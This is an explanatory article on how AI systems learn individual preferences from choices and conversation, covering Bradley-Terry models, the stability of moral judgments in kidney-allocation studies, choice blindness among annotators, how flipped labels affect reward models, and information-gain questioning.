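# Learning people's preferences from conversation, and the limits of predicting their considered views

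## What is being predicted: an answer now, an answer next week, or an answer after reflection

Preference prediction means using what a person has already said or chosen to work out how they would answer a new question. A system that does this is called a preference model. Psychologists and designers of recommender systems have long relied on such models. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, now rely on them too, because a system that acts on someone's behalf will face cases that person was never asked about.

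Take an invented person, Ana. An AI voice interviewer talks with her for two hours about her life and what she values, working through a fixed list of questions and composing follow-ups from her replies. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used this format with 1,052 American adults, and their transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Ana then judges 60 pairs of imaginary patients. Both patients in a pair need a kidney, only one kidney is available, and she has to choose who gets it. The task comes from Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, who described every patient by the same eight features. One of their pairs looks like this:

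| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 3 |
| Life years gained from the transplant | 10 | 10 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 5 |
| Expected weekly work hours afterwards | 20 | 20 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 1 |
| Past violent crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | obese | normal |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 5% | 5% |

Today Ana picks B. Three children depend on B, and for her that settles it.

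Two weeks later Ana sees the same pair again. The patients have swapped sides and the features are in a new order, a precaution Keswani and colleagues took so that people would not recognise repeated pairs. Past crimes now head the list, and she picks A. She has learned nothing about kidneys since the first time. She may have been tired, she may have been swayed by the order of the features, or she may have come to take violent crime more seriously, and we can't tell which from her choice alone.

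Now suppose Ana spends a year on the question. She reads about how hospitals allocate organs, talks to surgeons, patients and people with criminal records, and argues with friends who disagree with her. She ends up believing that neither parenthood nor a criminal record should affect who gets an organ, and that weight and drinking matter only through their effect on the transplant. Since A and B would each gain ten years, face the same risk of rejection and have waited equally long, she has no reason to prefer either and would draw lots.

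People may change their answers in less than a year. Two of the people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

Ana's choice of B is her current view, the answer she gives if asked now, with no new information and no time to think. Her choice of A is also a current view, but at a later date. Drawing lots is her considered view, the answer she would give after a stated process of informed reflection. A reflection procedure is the full description of that process, including how long it lasts, what information she gets, whose company she keeps and who influences her. If Ana had spent her year working with victims of violent crime, she might have settled on A. "What Ana would think on reflection" therefore does not pick out one answer until someone fixes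 the procedure, and philosophers disagree about which procedures deserve any authority.

In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) draws on a similar, older distinction between revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, and ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. Li observes that alignment methods mostly extrapolate from revealed preferences. A preference model that outputs B correctly predicts Ana's answer today, but not her answer in two weeks or a year. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier answer, later answer, or neither depends on whether the answer changed arbitrarily or because the person adopted new values.

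### Choices, ratings and conversation

Ana's 60 verdicts are pairwise choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the usual reason for collecting data in this form: people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign calibrated scores. Ana can choose B over A without deciding whether B deserves a seven or an eight.

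A rating evaluates one patient at a time, and the simplest kind is a thumbs up or a thumbs down. According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), that kind of rating can be cheaper and easier to give than a comparison, though comparisons are much better for ordering close contenders. If Ana gives both A and B a thumbs up, she hasn't said which of them should get the only kidney. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) argues for collecting both ratings and comparisons, and treats a rating as a comparison with a fictitious item. A thumbs up for B then counts as B beating an imaginary borderline patient, so one model can learn from both kinds of data.

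Neither kind of data contains Ana's reasons. In a sample pair from Keswani and colleagues, one patient is better off on seven of the eight features and equal on the last. A person who cared about any one of the seven could choose that patient. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, illustrate the difficulty with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would assume that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not. A standard statistical model lacks this background knowledge, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

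Ana may say in her interview that she would never hold a drink a day against anyone, which no single choice could establish. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model asks people open-ended questions and then predicts their decisions from the replies. But people are often vague about trade-offs when they talk. Ana could say "children come first" without saying how many violent crimes three children outweigh, while the pairs require her to decide that.

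### Fitting a scoring function

One way to turn Ana's choices into predictions is to give each patient a score and assume that she tends to choose whoever scores higher. The standard version is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the two patients' scores, and P(A over B) is the probability that Ana chooses A. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher.

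For the kidney task, Keswani and colleagues build a patient's score as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose Ana's weights come out at +0.4 for each child, −0.3 for each daily drink, −0.5 for each violent crime and −0.2 for each step up the weight scale, where obese is two steps above normal. The other four features are equal for A and B and cancel. A's score minus B's is then:

- children: 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2
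- drinks: −0.3 × (0 − 1) = +0.3
- crimes: −0.5 × (0 − 2) = +1.0
- weight: −0.2 × 2 = −0.4

The total is −0.3, and 1/(1 + exp(0.3)) is about 0.43. The model gives A a 43% chance and B 57%, so it predicts B without much confidence.

To find the weights, a program starts from arbitrary values and computes the probability that the formula assigns to each choice Ana made. It then adjusts the weights until the product of those probabilities is as large as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every patient's score doesn't change the probabilities.

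In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) fitted scores in two ways. Their patients varied on three two-valued attributes, which makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and each participant judged every pair. With so few patients, they could estimate a separate score for each. They also built scores from the attributes. Only the second method is useful for Ana, because eight features with many values each produce far more patients than she could ever see, and a separate score for a patient she has judged carries no information about one she has not.

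The method is limited by its assumption that one number per patient is enough. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this limitation with an invented example in which 100 people choose between three patients, two at a time. The first beats the second 63 times and the third 72 times, and the second beats the third 58 times. The best-fitting scores predict about 64, 71 and 59. They cannot match the counts exactly because only differences between scores matter, so three scores provide only two free numbers to fit three observed fractions.

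Circular preferences are a worse problem. Ana might favour B over A for the children, A over a third patient for the clean record, and the third patient over B for the longer wait. No set of scores makes all three choices more likely than not. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when choices break the model's assumption, fitting still settles on the closest predictions that the Bradley-Terry form allows. The model therefore produces scores whether or not Ana's judgments have the structure it assumes.

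A 50% prediction is also ambiguous, because the formula has no separate output for "these two have an equal claim". After her year of reflection, Ana gives no weight to any feature on which A and B differ, so their scores are equal and the formula returns 0.5. It returns the same figure for someone who picks at random because she has stopped reading the screen.

### Giving a language model the transcript

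The other method involves no fitting. Park and colleagues put a person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt, add up to four survey questions, and instruct the model to answer as that person would. Researchers often call the result a digital twin. It can take questions on any subject, even ones that share no features with anything the person has judged, because the model combines the transcript with general knowledge. In their example, a participant mentions being enrolled in school. The transcript doesn't say whether the participant has a workplace supervisor, but the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job and so no supervisor. If Ana told the interviewer that punishment should end when the sentence does, a language model might guess that she would discount B's crimes, although nobody had mentioned kidneys. This method can handle more questions but is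 less transparent, because there are no eight weights for Ana to inspect and dispute.

Some methods combine the two. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to turn the text of each option into 4,096 numbers and then fit a Bradley-Terry model to a person's choices. Because sixty choices are too few to estimate 4,096 weights, they first have a language model propose reasons for choosing either option, condense those reasons into ten named dimensions for moral dilemmas (such as privacy), and fit weights for the ten.

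### Cases nobody was asked about

The training of many AI systems already uses the Bradley-Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns scores that reproduce their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. People have judged almost none of the answers scored during training, so the method depends on predictions about unseen cases.

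Freedman and colleagues list reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. A self-driving car may have no time to consult a person. Decisions such as which advertisement to show are too trivial individually to ask a person about, though together they may matter a great deal. Some moral choices involve computations beyond human ability, as in a kidney exchange, where an algorithm searches for the best set of swaps among patients whose willing donors do not match them. In all of these cases, Ana could at most say beforehand how she would want such decisions made, and a preference model would have to predict the rest.

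### Held-out questions and retest agreement

A preference model must be tested on held-out questions, whose answers the tester hides from the model and later uses to check its predictions. Keswani and colleagues trained their individual models on 80% of a person's choices and tested them on the rest. For Ana's 60 pairs, that would mean 48 for training and 12 for testing. Answers are harder to hide when the model learns from conversation, because a person may reveal them while talking about something else. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar.

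A score on held-out questions means little unless we know how consistent the person is. Retest agreement is how often someone gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. If Ana judges her 60 pairs again after two weeks and 51 verdicts match, her retest agreement is 85%. Park and colleagues also used a two-week gap. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants saw the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over a similar period. Keswani and colleagues repeated six pairs twice within each session as well as across sessions, which helps distinguish a momentary slip from a change over days.

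A model's accuracy can exceed retest agreement. Suppose Ana picks B in a certain pair nine times out of ten, each time independently. Two of her answers then match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a model that always predicts B is right 90% of the time. The model does better because it always predicts her usual answer, while her earlier answer is sometimes a lapse. Retest agreement is still a useful yardstick for a model's accuracy, since it shows how well Ana's own earlier answer would have predicted her later one.

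Both measurements use answers that Ana actually gives, today or in two weeks. Her considered view provides no answer to test a model against unless someone takes her through the year of reading and argument and asks her at the end. Even if a model matched all 12 of her hidden answers today and all 12 again in two weeks, that would not show whether it would have predicted that she would draw lots.

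## Stable preferences, noise, and preferences formed in answering

A preference is stable if the person would give the same answer to the same case whenever and however someone asked, provided she learned nothing relevant in between. Ana's preference for B over A is stable only if she picks B both this week and in two weeks, and would also rate B above A if the researchers asked her for ratings instead of choices.

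Ana's switch to A after two weeks may have been a slip. Suppose she leans towards B but occasionally misreads a row or clicks on the wrong patient. These slips are random errors that favour neither option, so a model that averages many of her answers will recover her leaning towards B.

Ana's leaning may also have moved. The change is drift if it happened without new information or argument, as when violent crime bothers her slightly more each week, and learning if she found something out or thought something through. Averaging her answers does harm in both cases, because it includes answers from a leaning she no longer has. Giving more weight to her latest answers makes sense if she learned something, but it is less clearly justified if her leaning drifted.

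Alternatively, Ana may have had no view about these two patients until the question forced her to produce one. She would then have built her answer around whichever was at the top of the screen, children or crimes. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. A person forms it while answering, so it depends on how the question is asked. If she had no earlier leaning, averaging her answers can't recover one. A model could still predict such answers, but it would have to account for how the question will be presented.

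### Preferences made while answering

Some of the early evidence for construction comes from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes it. Participants chose between two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- a safe bet, with 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24
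- a long shot, with 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5

Participants chose between a safe bet and a long shot, each worth nine chips on average, and picked the two about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. About 88% asked more for the long shot, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. Choosing and pricing are both ways to measure which bet a person values more, but they gave opposite results for most people who chose the safe bet.

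Slovic attributes the reversal to how people set prices. They start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, usually by too little, so they overprice bets with big prizes. When they choose between bets, they attend more to the odds. If this explanation is right, reversals should be rarer with non-cash prizes, because a dinner or a cinema pass gives no figure to start from. In a later experiment by Slovic and two colleagues, reversals fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with non-cash prizes.

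Economists had good reason to resist the finding, because their theories assume that people have a single ranking of the options and that any fair method will reveal it. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections and designed experiments to discredit the result, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers later eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have discovered what they wanted, or they may only have learned that being inconsistent would lose them money.

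Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants kept choosing one bet while pricing the other higher, even when this let the experimenters take money from them over and over without ever playing a bet. Their answers were repeatable, but they had no single preference that held across both ways of asking. A high score on a retest with identical wording is therefore compatible with a preference formed in answering, because Ana could build the same answer from the same cues every time.

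Slovic also describes an experiment in which participants adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equally good, for example by balancing a typist's speed against accuracy. When they later had to choose between the matched options, they tended to take the one that was better on the attribute they considered more important. So even if Ana sincerely said A and B were equal, she might still tend to choose one over the other.

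Slovic contrasts this view with its rivals by quoting a comparison with three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On the third view, people have no preference for a questionnaire to measure until they answer it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1980), call it "an article of faith" among researchers that people hold well-defined opinions that careful questioning can bring out.

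The constructive view allows that people have values. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so people derive specific preferences from more basic values, looking for cues that may be helpful, irrelevant or manipulative. Ana believed that children and violent crime matter long before she joined the study, but she had never had to weigh three children against two convictions. Slovic limits his account to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a house or surgery. Choosing between strangers who need a kidney fits that description for almost everyone.

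### The same patients, up to ten times

Keswani and colleagues tested consistency over time on a much larger scale than earlier kidney studies. They invited people to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 132 finished all five sessions. The results cover only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. People who give up on a repetitive study may also be less careful during it, so the results could understate how inconsistent the whole group was.

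Six of the 60 pairs in each session were repeats. Each appeared twice in every session, so anyone who finished the study judged it ten times. The researchers varied how evenly the features were split. In two pairs, seven features favour one patient and one favours the other. In another two, including the pair Ana judged, two features favour each patient and four are equal. In the last two, four features favour each patient.

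They then calculated response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match her most common answer. If Ana picks B eight times out of ten, her response stability is 80% and her instability is 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and was higher for the balanced pairs than for the lopsided ones.

Those percentages reflect more inconsistency than they appear to. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, will contradict herself 32% of the time when she judges the pair twice (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A person who guessed every time would show roughly 38% instability over ten answers, not 50%, because ten coin flips average about 6.2 on the more common side. Over the six answers from three sessions, guessing would produce roughly 34%. An average of 20% is therefore about halfway between perfect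 consistency and guessing.

The study built on a smaller one, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, in which Boerstler and colleagues analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. The patients were simpler, with four or five features each. In the larger experiment, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

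How much people waver between two options seems to depend less on how many features differ than on how evenly the differences favor each option. One of Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs differed on all five features, as did the three hard pairs. In the larger study, people were steadier on the lopsided pairs, which differed on all eight features, than on pairs that differed on only four.

Carelessness doesn't explain well why people changed their answers either. Boerstler and colleagues found that on the three hard pairs, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. A confirmation box also let participants go back and change each choice, but they did so in fewer than 2% of trials on the repeated pairs, so they rarely saw a choice as a mistake when they made it.

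Keswani and colleagues found more instability on pairs that were close calls for the person, among people who weighed more features, and among people who took longer. They conclude that instability is not just random noise. But random noise would also produce the first pattern in someone whose values never change. The Bradley-Terry model gave Ana a 43% chance of picking A. Taken literally, this means she would pick A in about 43 of 100 repetitions while her weights for children, crimes, drinks and weight stayed the same. On a lopsided pair, the same weights would give nearly the same answer every time. So we can't tell from wavering on close calls whether a person's values have changed.

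### Steady answers and steady rules

To find out whether people's whole way of deciding had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's 60 answers. They then compared what the models for the same person predicted on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Two models can agree by luck, so the measure corrects for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

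If two of Ana's session models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, her model stability is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Across participants, model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

Models fitted to different sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person were perfectly consistent, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with simulated participants who always followed a fixed list of rules. For their larger experiment, simple linear models fitted to different sessions of a simulated participant disagreed on 11% of pairs, while those fitted to a real participant's sessions disagreed on 17%. The difference of about six percentage points could come from drift or equally from random error in the answers.

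Keswani and colleagues sorted their participants on both measures, splitting the group at the median each time:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | How they used the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features from the start, and on fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a wider mix, then narrowed it |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many features throughout |
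| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on the most features, and kept changing their relative importance |

The labels are relative, because a split at the median puts about half the participants on the unstable side however consistent they all are. The two measures also had a correlation of 0.65, which is why most people fall in the first or last row.

The 55 people with unstable answers and stable models changed their answers to the repeated pairs, but the rule that best described each session hardly changed. Random error around a settled way of deciding would produce roughly this pattern, particularly in people who weigh many features and so face many close calls. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are harder to interpret. They decided faster than the 55, and their shifting priorities might reflect guesswork, a fresh judgment of each case, or values that were still forming.

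These differences affected how well a model could predict people. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network for each participant to score patients and tested it on that participant's held-out pairs. The networks' average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 percentage points for a version of GPT-2, an older language model, trained on everyone's pooled answers, but it was smaller only because this model did worse than the individual networks for every group.

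The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, prediction errors increased in three of the four comparisons as the number of questions between the training and test answers grew. Random error at a constant rate would make predictions poor from the start, but not steadily worse. This pattern is therefore better evidence that preferences changed than inconsistent answers on single pairs are, though it can't distinguish drift from learning.

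### When a rule gets simpler

Participants who gave stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Ana might begin by considering children, crimes, drinks and weight, and by the fifth session look only at children. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people get mentally tired and concentrate on the feature they care about most because that takes less effort. The other, which draws on the idea of constructed preferences, is that people start with a complicated way of deciding because they don't yet know what matters to them, and simplify it as they work that out.

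A preference model should treat the two cases differently. If Ana was tired, her early answers represent her better, since she gave them while considering everything on the screen. Her late answers represent her better if she was making up her mind, because she was still forming her view when she gave the early ones. But her choices could be identical in both cases, so a model fitted to them would give a large weight to children and almost none to anything else, without showing whether she was tired or making up her mind.

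The timing of the sessions is weak evidence against ordinary tiredness, since they took about 22 minutes each and were usually about two days apart, so a participant could arrive rested every time. Boredom with the task, however, could well build up from one session to the next. After the fifth session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how much each feature had influenced them. The people with stable answers tended to name more features than their choices seemed to depend on. This would fit someone who still thought drinking mattered but no longer bothered to read that row, as well as someone who had stopped caring about drinking without noticing. The differences between groups were only borderline significant on one comparison of stated and inferred importance, and absent on two others.

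Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why a person's preferences changed, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Ana's reasons would help if she could report them accurately, but experiments on choice blindness suggest she might not always be able to.

### Choices that someone else has swapped

Choice blindness is a person's failure to notice that someone has replaced her choice with the option she rejected. In the original experiments, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly switched the faces, and asked for an explanation of the choice. People caught 13% of the switches as they happened, and many gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

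In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the kind of work used to train AI systems. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of short chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. After four of the 20 choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better. The other answer was no longer on the screen. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unchallenged. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, but this treats the 200 swaps as independent even though each person contributed four, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

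In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star", and the participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

Wu sorted all 200 explanations by which answer they drew on:

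| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the answer the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models did most of this sorting, and Wu acknowledges that more checking by people would strengthen it.

People notice reversals of their answers more often when the subject is their own moral attitudes. In experiments by Hall and colleagues, which Wu summarises, participants caught between a third and a half of the reversals as they happened. Even so, many defended the opposite of what they had said on contested issues. The effect can also persist after the deception. Wu cites studies in which people later favoured a face they had been led to think they chose, and in which reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted how they intended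 to vote.

### Does an unnoticed swap mean there was no preference?

A person can have a preference and still not challenge a swap. To challenge it, she has to remember which answer she picked, see that the one on the screen is different, and be willing to say so, and any of these can fail. So although Wu treats the results as evidence that preferences are constructed, an unchallenged swap doesn't establish that the person had no preference.

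Wu's own data suggest that people sometimes remembered more than they reported. For 69 of the 182 swaps that nobody objected to, participants gave explanations that fitted the original choice, so they evidently remembered something of what they had liked. Nine others never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, though some may have worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them. Wu also cites a 2025 study that measured people's pupils and suggested that some apparent failures to notice involve covert awareness. Wu replies that covert awareness makes no difference to AI training, because annotation platforms record labels and not private doubts. That may be right about the records, but it gives no reason to think that the person lacked a preference.

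The stakes were also low. Endorsing the wrong chatbot answer had no consequences for anyone, and a worker who thinks the website has made a mistake may find it easier to write two sentences and move on than to complain. The text was unfamiliar too, since participants were comparing brief answers to questions they hadn't asked, and it is easy to forget which of two such answers one preferred a moment ago. The higher detection rates for moral attitudes fit this explanation, although those experiments differed from Wu's in method as well as subject. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since people still missed at least half of the reversals of their own moral views.

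A more direct test would present the same pair again, without any swap, and see whether people made the same choice. Wu lists this as future work. The kidney studies included such a test with their own material, and even on the hardest pairs, people gave their usual answer about 80% of the time on average. That is more consistent than guessing and suggests that people can have a real leaning on an unfamiliar question. It is unknown whether the same people would notice a swapped patient.

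Choice blindness is stronger evidence about reasons than about preferences. In 42 cases, a participant explained a choice by citing features of the answer she had rejected. Even if she was sincere, those features cannot have caused her choice. If Ana says she chose B because of the children, that is useful evidence of what she values and would defend, but it may not be why she clicked B. Keswani and colleagues' proposal to collect reasons still makes sense, as long as nobody treats the reasons as a record of how people chose.

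### Training on reversed labels

Wu's human experiment suggests that showing people their past labels and asking for confirmation would catch few errors. It does not show that 91% of training labels are wrong, because the swap occurred after participants had made their choice, and an ordinary annotation platform would have stored that choice correctly.

To study the effect of wrong labels, Wu ran a separate experiment with no human participants. It used a public collection of 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers, each labelled with the answer an annotator preferred. Wu reversed a random share of the labels and trained reward models on the altered data. A reward model is the scoring model in the training method from the previous section. The gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers shows how strongly it favours one over the other.

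Random reversals shrink that gap. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores should differ by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, the first answer wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the fitted gap falls by more than half, to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The first answer still has the higher score, so a test that checks only which answer scores higher would miss the change. If half the labels are reversed, the gap disappears.

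Wu's models behaved much like this. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap in a small model with 86 million parameters, and reversing about 33% halved it in a larger one with 2 billion. The small model's accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed, so an engineer who watched only accuracy might not notice a problem.

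The weaker scores made the reward models worse at selecting answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer, and then rated the selections with a model trained on the original labels. Selection by a model trained on the original labels improved the ratings by 0.335 on average. Selection by a model trained with half the labels reversed was no better than picking an answer at random, even though that model's own scores for its selections kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. It had also developed an unintended tendency to score longer answers higher.

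People's inconsistencies aren't random, however. In the kidney studies, they clustered on close calls. Wu therefore also reversed labels selectively. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps almost destroyed the model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Ordinary wavering should do less damage than this, because a person who wavers gives a mixture of answers, whereas Wu reversed every one of the close pairs, which teaches the model the wrong order throughout that part of the data. If Ana picks B six times in ten, a model trained on enough of her choices will correctly put B slightly ahead.

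## How an AI draws out preferences through questions and conversation

A model can average out Ana's wavering only if she answers enough questions, and she will lose patience long before the AI runs out of questions to ask, so the choice of questions matters. The AI can ask about her life in general, in case something she says bears on kidneys. It can choose each question based on what it still doesn't know about her. Or it can prompt her to think about the problem first and learn from what she says as she does.

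### A life story with follow-ups

Park and colleagues took their interview script from the American Voices Project, a national study of Americans' lives, because outside researchers had written it without their tests in mind. The abridged version has 99 questions, starting with a request for the person's life story and later covering subjects such as race and experiences of arrest.

The AI interviewer reads each scripted question aloud, word for word. After each reply, a language model assesses whether the person has answered the question, then either composes a follow-up or moves on. If someone says she is a dentist when asked her profession, no follow-up is needed. If she mentions that she was born in New Hampshire and enjoyed nature there, the interviewer might ask which trails she remembers. Interviews averaged about 82 follow-ups, and a time limit on each question keeps the interview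 to about two hours.

Language models can miss details in very long prompts, so the AI interviewer notes a few short facts from each stretch of conversation, such as "outdoorsy" for the woman from New Hampshire. It writes the next question using these notes and the last 5,000 characters of the transcript. In a pilot with 35 interviews, 10 by people and 25 by the AI, predictions of survey answers were about equally accurate with either kind of transcript.

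The follow-up questions are meant to complete an answer, whatever the topic. They aren't chosen to help predict Ana's choice between two patients, and after two hours she may not have mentioned illness at all. This breadth suits a model that must answer questions on every subject, and the transcripts did raise accuracy on a general social survey. But they contained explicit answers to only about one in ten survey questions, and answers could be inferred for about four in ten.

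### Choosing a question by what its answer would settle

Suppose a model considers it equally likely that Ana thinks a criminal record should count against a patient and that she thinks it shouldn't. Asking her whether hospitals should treat kidney failure wouldn't help it find out which, since she would say yes either way. Asking whether hospitals should check criminal records is much better, because her answer would depend on which view she holds.

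Expected information gain measures this difference. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p of being yes, the entropy is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 90% or 10%, and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a question is then:

EIG = H(answer) − average H(answer if the hypothesis were known)

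Say Ana would answer "yes" with 90% probability if the first hypothesis is true and 10% if the second is. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, so the overall probability of a yes is 50% and the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Given either hypothesis, the entropy would be 0.47 bits. The question therefore yields 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits of information. Measuring the drop in uncertainty about Ana gives the same result, because a yes raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%, which cuts that uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47.

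| Chance of "yes" on the first hypothesis | Chance of "yes" on the second | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

The second row shows why the formula needs the subtraction. If Ana would flip a coin under either hypothesis, the model can't predict her answer, but it also learns nothing from hearing it. The table also shows the effect of response instability. If Ana departs from her leaning 20% of the time on a question, her answer provides about half as much information as it would if she departed from it 10% of the time.

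In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) use a language model to make this calculation. The model writes a list of hypotheses, discards those that conflict with the answers so far, and treats the rest as equally likely. It then proposes several questions, estimates how each hypothesis would answer them, and asks the one with the highest expected gain. It repeats these steps after each reply.

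They illustrate the method with the game Twenty Questions, in which a player must identify a hidden person. Once earlier answers have established that the person is a man born in the twentieth century, asking whether he is European might gain 0.80 bits of information. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal might gain 0.01, because the answer would be uncertain even if his identity were known. Across the models and targets they tested, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting a model to ask questions. Discarding hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out was important because even GPT-4o kept proposing them.

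Discarding hypotheses is riskier with preferences. The hidden person in Twenty Questions has a fixed birthplace, but Ana might misread a question or give an answer she would reverse next week, and the model could then discard the correct hypothesis. Choudhury and colleagues discard a hypothesis only if it makes an observed answer sufficiently unlikely. For someone who wavers, that threshold would have to be lenient, so more hypotheses would remain and the model would need to ask more questions.

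The measure agrees fairly well with human judgments of which questions are useful. For *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), an annotator saw 200 pairs of questions without their scores and chose the one in each pair that would better narrow down a set of possibilities. In 153 pairs, the annotator chose the question with the higher expected gain. The expected gain also depends on whether people answer. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), which deals with groups, includes the probability of a response in the calculation. If the model learns nothing from silence, a 0.53-bit question that half the people skip is worth about 0.27 bits.

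### Five minutes of questions

GATE (generative active task elicitation) skips the calculation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, the researchers give GPT-4 the conversation so far and instruct it to produce the most informative next question. They tried three versions, in which the model invents cases for the person to judge, asks yes-or-no questions, or asks open-ended questions.

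The experiments had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which news articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each participant spent up to five minutes either answering GPT-4's questions or using an older method, which was writing a paragraph about their preferences or, for some people in the news experiment, labelling articles from an existing collection. Everyone then judged held-out cases (16 articles, 28 bread scenarios or 54 addresses), while GPT-4 estimated the probability of each answer from what the person had written. The main score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer, tracked minute by minute so that faster methods scored higher.

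Open-ended questions did better than every older method for news and email. For email, though, they didn't significantly improve on having no information about the person, and the written paragraphs they beat had made predictions slightly worse. For the bread scenarios, the subject closest to Ana's, open-ended questions only matched the written paragraphs, but with 20 to 30 people per method, the study could have missed a modest difference.

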